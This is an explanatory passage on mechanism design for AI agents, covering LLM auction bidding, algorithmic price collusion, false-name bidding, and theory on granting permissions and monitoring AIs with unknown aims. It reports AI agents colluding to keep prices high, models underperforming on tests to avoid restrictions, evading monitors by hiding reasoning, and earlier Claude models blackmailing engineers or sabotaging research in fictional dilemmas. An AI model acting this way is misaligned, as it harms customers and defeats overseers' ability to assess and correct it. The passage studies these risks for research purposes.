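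Before each bid, the models wrote a short plan. When a plan included an amount, the bid was almost always very close to it. The most common plan was to bid a little below the true value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o wrote this plan about two-thirds of the time in both types of auction.

The models' bids and their explanations did not improve together. After the models read why honesty was safe, their average error, counting bids that were too high as well as too low, fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of their 600 written plans stated the reason. When another prompt told models to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the average error barely changed. Zhu and colleagues measured understanding mainly by searching short plans for key phrases, so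 the models may have used the advice without repeating it. Someone choosing a prompt would do better to check the bids than the plans. The benefit of the advice about honesty in auctions is also somewhat uncertain, because it narrowly misses statistical significance after a correction for the 20 prompts tested.

Stronger models needed much less help. In sealed second-price auctions, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed their true values by an average of only 3 cents. But two of them made large errors when the payment was described as a "price to win" set by the other bids, a wording much like the menu explanation that helped people understand deferred acceptance. Claude Sonnet 5, which had been bidding exactly its value, now missed by $8.70 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by $2.24. Sonnet 5 had often worked out the equilibrium strategy for a first-price auction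 instead, which with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value, or $20 for a value of $30. The rewording made no difference to the two GPT-5 models.

### The same rules with different models

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a sealed second-price auction 30 times with each of two Llama models from Meta. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 trials, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

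If the other two values were 40 and 65 and those bidders were honest, any bid above 65 would have won at the same price. An operator who looked only at the results would not notice that one model was misreporting, and a company that replaced the model behind its bidding agent might not notice either. The experiment is small, however, and it counted bids of 89 and 75 as equally untruthful.

The same two models also negotiated over two goods, with 100 units of each. In the basic version, one side valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other side had the opposite values. Giving each side all of the good it preferred would yield a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally would yield 300, or 75% of the maximum. When the models negotiated freely and reached a deal, they achieved about 75 to 76% of the maximum on average, little better than an equal split. Requiring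 a fixed format for offers and using software to check each message raised this to 78% for the smaller model and 83% for the larger one.

When a language model judges participants' reports and decides their pay, the wording of a report can sway its judgment. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) therefore proposes "settlement factorization", which lets an adviser's report influence the decision but not the evaluation that sets that adviser's pay.

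### How sellers keep prices high without an agreement

A bidder in a second-price auction has the same best bid whatever rivals do, but a seller's best price depends on how rivals will respond. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied a simulated market in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. If each seller considered only the current round, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price in this market. A monopolist owning both companies would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, the profits per round are roughly as follows.

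| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

Cutting the price brings the first seller an extra 7.3 for one round. If the second seller responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the first loses 11.5 in every later round. Let $H$ be the profit at the high price, $D$ the profit from undercutting and $C$ the competitive profit. Let $\delta$ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

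$$\frac{H}{1-\delta} \ge D + \frac{\delta C}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{D-H}{D-C}.$$

The threshold here is about 0.4, so even a fairly impatient seller would rather avoid a price war. Two sellers can reason this way without speaking to each other. In theory, high prices can last, but real sellers or their software may never reach them.

Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs could reach them. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much profit each price is likely to bring in the long run, given the prices in recent rounds. Usually the program picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries one at random. If it charges $p$ in situation $s$, earns $\pi$ and ends up in situation $s'$, it updates one entry in the table:

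$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old estimates.

The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. They usually settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. This pattern matters because programs can also charge high prices by failing to learn, and an owner would soon replace such a program. Prices stayed well above the competitive level with three or four sellers, though by less than with two.

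The main weakness was that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price a day, even 100,000 rounds would take 274 years.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each model saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a machine. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

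Small differences in the prompt changed the prices the models set. One prompt warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and another pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. The first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Someone reading both would probably not guess that the first was much worse for customers.

Fish and colleagues tested whether the models' written notes affected their prices by resetting the simulation and replacing a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, so the notes had a modest effect on later prices. The main finding also held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

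Models can also collude openly if they can talk to each other. The forum post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* reports that models from every major developer formed cartels in a simulated market through an optional chat channel. One seller proposed a common price to another and added "No undercutting". The models were instructed to maximise profit, but nobody told them to collude.

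### How far the results apply to real markets

Competing companies seldom use identical software with identical goals. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when sellers differ. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and made sellers more or less patient by instructing them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

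| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory. A short-sighted seller has a low $\delta$ and gains from cutting its price. A seller that cannot see its rivals' past prices cannot reliably punish a cut. With more sellers, each has a smaller share of the market and more to gain by undercutting the rest. If $n$ sellers offer identical products, each earns $1/n$ of the total profit at the high price but can take nearly all of it for one round, so the threshold for $\delta$ is $1 - 1/n$, or 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for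 five. The jump to 36% with three sellers does not follow this pattern. A difference in size between models also did little to lower prices, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

Fish and colleagues found that their results held when the two companies used different pricing software, so differences between sellers don't always protect customers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, add that how a company uses a model can matter as much as which model it uses. In their main market, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and most ordinary learning programs end up near the competitive price. Language models that set a price every round after seeing the full history of rivals' prices could keep prices high. Models that chose a range of prices every 25 rounds, after reading a summary of their own profits, moved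 towards the competitive price when they faced each other. When models using different methods competed, one sometimes set a high price that the other regularly undercut, and both earned more than they would have under full competition. A regulator who examined only the model and its prompt could miss these effects.

Evidence from real companies is thinner. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and cite research showing that companies that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than others. Companies with growing market power may also be quicker to buy the software, so this does not prove that AI caused the increase. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors used it. This supports both the concern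 about pricing software and the claim that differences between sellers matter.

Pricing software can also benefit customers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes evidence that the software makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower them in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts encourage cartel members to undercut each other when they expect high demand.

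The experiments show that collusion without an agreement is possible, but not how common it is. The risk is probably greatest where two or three sellers use similar software and can see each other's prices. It would grow if many companies bought their pricing agents from the same few suppliers.

Competition law usually targets agreements between companies, so it is poorly suited to models that independently learn not to undercut each other. Cases are easier to bring when sellers share a tool or data. The US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, focused on information sharing, and Keppo and colleagues' result on unequal data supports the reasoning behind the case. According to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026), California consumers filed a proposed class action in June 2026 against petrol station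 operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP, alleging that the operators used an AI pricing tool to raise prices illegally.

### One bidder under two names

AI agents are also easy to copy, which lets one bidder pretend to be several. Suppose a seller offers two items in a pivot auction, where each winner pays the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. One bidder values the pair at 100 and another values it at 80, and a single item is worth nothing to either. If both bid honestly, the first wins the pair and pays 80.

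Now the second bidder enters under two names, each offering 80 for one item. The offers total 160 and beat the first bidder's 100. If one of the false bidders were absent, the best outcome for the others would be worth 100, with the first bidder taking both items. With that false bidder present, the others get only 80, the reported value of the other false bidder's item. Each false bidder therefore pays the difference, 20.

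| | Honest bids | Two false names |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the pair | The bidder who values it at 100 | The bidder who values it at 80 |
| Seller receives | 80 | 40 |
| Second bidder's gain | 0 | 40 |

The pivot auction is strategy-proof, which means that a participant cannot gain by sending one false report, but this guarantee does not cover a participant who sends two under different names. The auctioneer cannot detect the trick from the bids, because two real bidders who each wanted one item at 80 would make the same offers, and the auctioneer would be right to sell to them. False names do not help a bidder in a second-price auction for a single item, because an extra bid can only raise the price the bidder pays.

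People can use false names too, but they need accomplices or extra accounts and the time to manage them. An AI agent can easily run many accounts. An entry fee of more than 20 per name would make the trick unprofitable in this example, but it would also keep out honest bidders who expected only a small gain. The seller could instead offer the two items only as a pair. The first bidder would then win and pay 80, whatever names the second one used. But if two real bidders each valued one item at 80, the pair would still go to the bidder who valued it at 100, even though the other two valued the items at 160 in total.

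Identity checks avoid these losses if they identify the person or company behind each agent. Knowing which model is bidding would not be enough, because two copies of the same model may legitimately represent different owners.

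## Choosing rewards and permissions for an AI whose aims are unknown

The experiments with bidding and pricing agents gave each model a goal and measured how well it pursued that goal. Mechanism design is harder when nobody knows what an AI system is trying to achieve. Training produces a system's aims and abilities together, and its developers learn about both afterwards by testing it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) adapted the standard theory to this situation. They say an AI "wants" something if its choices consistently favour that thing, regardless of how the system works internally.

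An employer usually knows roughly what a worker wants and can get some idea of the worker's abilities from a reference, but the designer of rules for an AI may know neither its aims nor its abilities. Honest reports are also not enough. An auctioneer who has honest bids only has to hand over the object, while an AI that has honestly described its abilities still has to do the work, and might do something else instead. A wage costs the employer money, but a reward in training is a number that a program uses to adjust the system, and it costs the designer almost nothing. That adjustment changes what the system later tends to do, whereas the theory of wages takes the worker's motives as given.

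### How much freedom to give a biased agent

Suppose an AI decides how much of a budget to spend on each task. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the AI can see it. The AI always wants to spend 0.2 more than the right amount. The designer's loss is the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

| What the designer permits | Expected squared error |
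|---|---|
| Any amount | 0.040 |
| Up to 0.9 | 0.031 |
| Up to 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Up to 0.7 | 0.032 |
| Only 0.5 | 0.083 |

With complete freedom, the AI is always 0.2 too high, and the square of 0.2 is 0.04. Fixing the amount at 0.5 removes the bias but wastes everything the AI knows. A ceiling of 0.8 is a compromise. It makes no difference when the right amount is below 0.6, because the AI then wants less than 0.8 anyway. Above 0.6, the AI spends exactly 0.8, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little. The expected loss is

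$$0.6 \times 0.04 + \int_{0.6}^{1} (0.8-\theta)^2\,d\theta \approx 0.029,$$

where $\theta$ is the right amount.

The best ceiling is the midpoint of the range of right amounts it affects. If the bias is $b$, a ceiling of $c$ affects right amounts from $c-b$ to 1, so the best ceiling is $c = 1-b$. The loss is then $b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$. At a bias of 0.5 this equals the loss from a fixed amount, so an AI with a larger bias should have no discretion.

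A designer who knew the bias could do better still with a reward. Suppose the AI's own loss is the square of its distance from what it wants. At the right amount, it then gains at a rate of 0.4 for each extra unit it spends. A charge of 0.4 per unit cancels that gain, so the AI spends the right amount every time. But if the true bias is 0.3, the AI still spends 0.1 too much under the same charge. If there is no bias, it spends 0.2 too little, which is as bad as the original overspending.

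### Abilities that an AI can hide but not fake

In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, an AI's type consists of what it wants, which actions it can take and what it can find out. The designer commits to rules, and the AI then reports its type through a statement, a test score or its record during a trial period. Based on that report, the rules determine a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards, in which a reward of minus infinity is a ban. The AI then learns more about its circumstances and acts.

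When a test requires an AI to demonstrate an ability, the AI can understate that ability but not overstate it. A system that can write a working program can deliberately fail to do so, but one that lacks the skill cannot pass the test.

The revelation principle still holds, but the AI must now follow the recommended plan as well as report its type honestly. The rules must therefore deter combinations of lying and disobedience. For example, an AI might gain nothing by understating its abilities and then behaving like a weaker system, but gain a lot by understating them and then using them in full.

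As in the original version, the principle holds only if the designer keeps their word. If a company promises that a high score will not lead to restrictions and then sees an alarming score, it will be tempted to restrict the system anyway. An AI that expected this would have no reason to be honest. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that designers may revise the rules in response to what an AI does, but leave the problem to future work.

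If developers retrain an AI whenever they notice a fault, the faults they miss remain. Repeating this process selects for faults that are hard to notice, and can produce a system that behaves as if it were hiding something, even if it has no plan to do so.

### When it helps to ask first

Whether a designer should test an AI's abilities before granting permissions depends on how ability relates to bias. Suppose two systems are equally likely, a weaker one that can spend up to 0.9 and a stronger one that can spend up to 1. One has a bias of 0.1, for which the best spending ceiling is 0.9, and the other has a bias of 0.4, for which the best ceiling is 0.6.

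| Situation | Ceiling for the weaker system | Ceiling for the stronger system | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger system is less biased, designer asks | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.042 |
| Stronger system is more biased, designer somehow knows which is which | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.042 |
| Stronger system is more biased, designer asks and it poses as the weaker one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.055 |
| Stronger system is more biased, one ceiling for both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.047 |

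If the stronger system is less biased, it can earn more freedom by showing what it can do. The weaker system cannot imitate it, so testing works as well as full knowledge. If the stronger system is more biased, the designer would like to give it less freedom, but then it can gain freedom by underperforming on the test. The designer can prevent this only by never lowering the ceiling on freedom as demonstrated ability rises. Because the ideal ceiling is lower for the stronger system, the best available choice is the same ceiling for both, and the test does not help the designer.

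Leading AI companies commit to stricter safeguards for models that show more dangerous abilities on tests. This is sensible if the scores reflect the models' real abilities, but it gives a badly aligned model a reason to score low. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

The encouraging half of the result is harder to apply, because it assumes that the designer knows exactly how bias varies with ability, so that a test of ability is also a test of aims. No developer knows this. If all the systems have the same abilities and differ only in their aims, any of them can pose as any other. In that case, provided none of the biases is too large, no menu of permissions does better than a single ceiling for all of them. The best ceiling is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. For a bias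 equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, that is about 0.72.

Other kinds of report are easier to fake than ability. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) examines a designer who can only score an AI's reports and decide whether they pass a threshold for approval. There, accurate reporting conflicts with the AI's interest in acting on its own. If an AI must appear 90% sure before it may proceed, it has a reason to say 90% when it is 80% sure, and nothing exposes the exaggeration the way a program that fails to run exposes a false claim of ability.

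### Scoring AIs against each other

Bergemann and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a designer working with several AIs can get them to do anything they are able to do, regardless of the AIs' aims. The designer scores each AI's report by how well it predicts the others' reports.

In a small version with two AIs, conditions are good half the time, and both AIs then see a high signal. When conditions are bad, one AI, chosen at random, sees a low signal and the other sees a high one. The designer wants both to act boldly in good conditions and cautiously in bad ones, but both AIs always prefer to act boldly. An AI that sees a high signal believes there is a 2/3 probability that the other saw one too. An AI that sees a low signal is certain that the other saw a high one.

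The designer treats each report as a prediction of the other AI's report and scores it with a rule that gives accurate predictions the highest average reward.

| | The other AI reports high | The other AI reports low |
|---|---|---|
| Report high | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Report low | 1 | −1 |

After a high signal, an honest report earns 5/9 on average and a false one earns 1/3. After a low signal, an honest report earns 1 and a false one earns 7/9. The honest report earns 2/9 more in both cases. The designer then subtracts from each AI's reward whatever that AI would gain by acting boldly, and bans every action except the one the reports call for.

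In general, an AI may have more to gain from lying, so the designer must multiply the scores by a large enough number. If an AI could gain as much as $M$ by lying, and honesty scores $\delta$ more than lying before multiplication, a multiplier of $M/\delta$ is always enough. With $M = 10$ and $\delta = 2/9$, the multiplier is 45. But if one type thinks the other AI will report high with probability 60% and another type thinks 61%, $\delta$ is only 0.0002, and with the same $M$ the multiplier is 50,000.

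This is why the result needs free and unlimited rewards. No employer could offer workers such stakes, and few workers would accept the risk of an enormous loss because a colleague happened to give an unlikely answer. The result also needs different types to have different beliefs, because if a well-meaning AI and a badly aligned one expect the same reports from the others, $\delta$ is zero and no multiplier is large enough.

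That condition may well fail for AI systems, because two versions of a model trained on the same data could easily make the same predictions about their peers while having different aims. The designer also has to know what each type believes, and each AI has to expect the others to be honest. If the AIs can coordinate on a false report, the scores no longer protect the designer.

A more modest form of the idea has some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues report that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used an expert model to predict how one model's answer should relate to another's, and scored the answers using those predictions. Training on these scores recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive. The experiment dealt with getting true answers to questions, which is a much smaller problem than controlling what an AI does.

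### A monitor with its own bias

Developers increasingly use a weaker, more trusted AI to monitor a stronger one. Suppose the monitor cannot judge the right amount to spend but can see how biased the stronger AI is. The monitor has a bias of 0.1, meaning it wants to spend 0.1 too much. The stronger AI has a bias of either 0 or 0.3. The designer can let the monitor approve or reject the stronger AI (rejection fixes the amount at 0.5), choose which amounts to permit, or set the stronger AI's rewards. Bergemann and colleagues' formulas give the following expected losses.

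| Chance that the stronger AI is biased | Monitor approves or rejects | Monitor sets permissions | Monitor sets rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

A monitor that sets rewards always gets its preferred outcome, which is 0.1 too high, so the designer always loses 0.01. The designer should accept this loss only if the stronger AI is biased often enough. If the AI is usually unbiased, the designer should give the monitor less power, because a powerful monitor also distorts decisions that the AI would have got right. Limiting the monitor's power is therefore a partial answer here to Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians.

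A cleverer scheme makes it best for the monitor to report the stronger AI's bias truthfully, even if the designer knows only an upper limit on the monitor's own bias. If the report is wrong, the rewards lead the stronger AI to take an extreme action in some cases, and larger errors make this more frequent. The monitor strongly dislikes extreme actions, so in theory it always reports correctly and they never happen. But an honest monitor that misjudged the bias by 0.02 would cause the outcome a designer most wants to prevent, an extreme action, about 2% of the time.

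All these results assume that the monitor can see the stronger AI's bias, for example by reading its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Monitors may therefore have less written reasoning to check, and Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

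### Do models have stable preferences?

The theory applies only if an AI's choices are consistent enough to count as preferences. Bergemann and colleagues cite two studies that support this assumption. Chen, Liu and co-authors found in 2023 that GPT's choices in budgeting problems often passed standard tests of consistency. Mazeika and co-authors found in 2025 that larger models' choices were more often transitive, meaning that a model that chose A over B and B over C also chose A over C. There is also an economic argument that companies will keep pushing AI systems to be more consistent, because an agent that contradicts itself is not worth much.

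However, measured preferences can depend on the prompt. Describing the payment rule differently made Claude Sonnet 5 stop bidding honestly in Zhu and colleagues' auctions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario that tempted it to sabotage research, and it misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

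Bergemann and colleagues reply that their results can apply to a model together with its prompt. This keeps the mathematics valid but makes the results less useful to a designer who tests an AI in one setting and then grants it permissions in another. The designer needs the AI to have the same preferences in both settings. If a new name or task changes those preferences, the agent that was tested is not the one receiving the permissions.

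### When the reward changes the agent

In the equations, an AI's total payoff is the payoff from its existing aims plus the reward, and those aims stay fixed. But training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so a reward given now becomes part of what the system wants later. Research on crowding out suggests that payments can change people's motives too, but as a side effect, whereas training is intended to change what the system wants.

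The charge of 0.4 per unit therefore has an uncertain effect as a training reward. It might produce an AI that aims to spend the right amount, or one that spends the right amount only on the kinds of task it was trained on. The multiplier of 50,000 has the same problem, because a large number in a training program does not guarantee an equally strong motive. Permissions are less exposed to this problem because they limit what a finished system can do, whatever its aims.

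Experiments by Anthropic in 2026 show that rewarded behaviour may reveal little about the motive behind it. Researchers trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a fondness for American products. They then trained both copies on identical examples of cheese preferences. The two copies answered new questions differently, each following the value in its own documents.

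Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged work in fictional dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this, to see which kinds of training carry over to new situations.

| Training material | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
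| Nearly three times as many of the examples with explanations | About 1% |
| Good advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples and used about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in the advice conversations faced no temptation itself. It also did better on a separate, broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Training on test-like examples raised the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. This is another case of the multitask problem, with the test as the measured task. It also leaves developers without a test they could once use to detect misbehaviour.

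Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it right actions. The evidence is good, but it does not separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of better answers. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Most of the experiments trained the model to imitate examples instead of rewarding it, though the researchers report similar effects with rewards.

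Other recent evidence on how well such training carries over is mixed. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These findings are compatible, because correcting a fault that has several public benchmarks is much easier than training a character that holds up in situations nobody has thought of.

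To use rewards well, a designer would need to predict which motives they will produce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal method for measuring which pressures in training make a given trait more common. The method could eventually help designers predict the effects of rewards in training, as wage theory helps employers predict the effects of pay, but so far it measures only the pressures on traits that researchers have already chosen to look for.

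### What a contract leaves out

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had earlier put less weight on finding the right reward. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), they compared an AI's reward to an incomplete contract, one that does not cover everything that might matter. Nearly all contracts between people are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation or prove in court everything that happened.

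Suppose a removal company pays its workers for each box they carry, and a vase is in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the workers will walk around this one because a court would hold them to reasonable care, their employer would hear about the damage, and most people think it is wrong to break someone's belongings. Law and shared norms cover what the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded for each box has only that reward to guide it. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the next house may contain something else that the reward does not protect, such as a cat.

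The comparison suggests that adding more rewards will never be enough, and that an AI needs some way to fill gaps as a decent person would. This looks more achievable than it did in 2018, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can explain why the vase matters. But an AI can know a norm without acting on it, and much of what makes people keep their contracts doesn't apply to an AI, which has no savings to lose in a lawsuit. Training on reasons is an attempt to supply the missing norms directly. Its success so far makes it the most promising response to incomplete rewards, but developers still can't predict which gaps it will fill.
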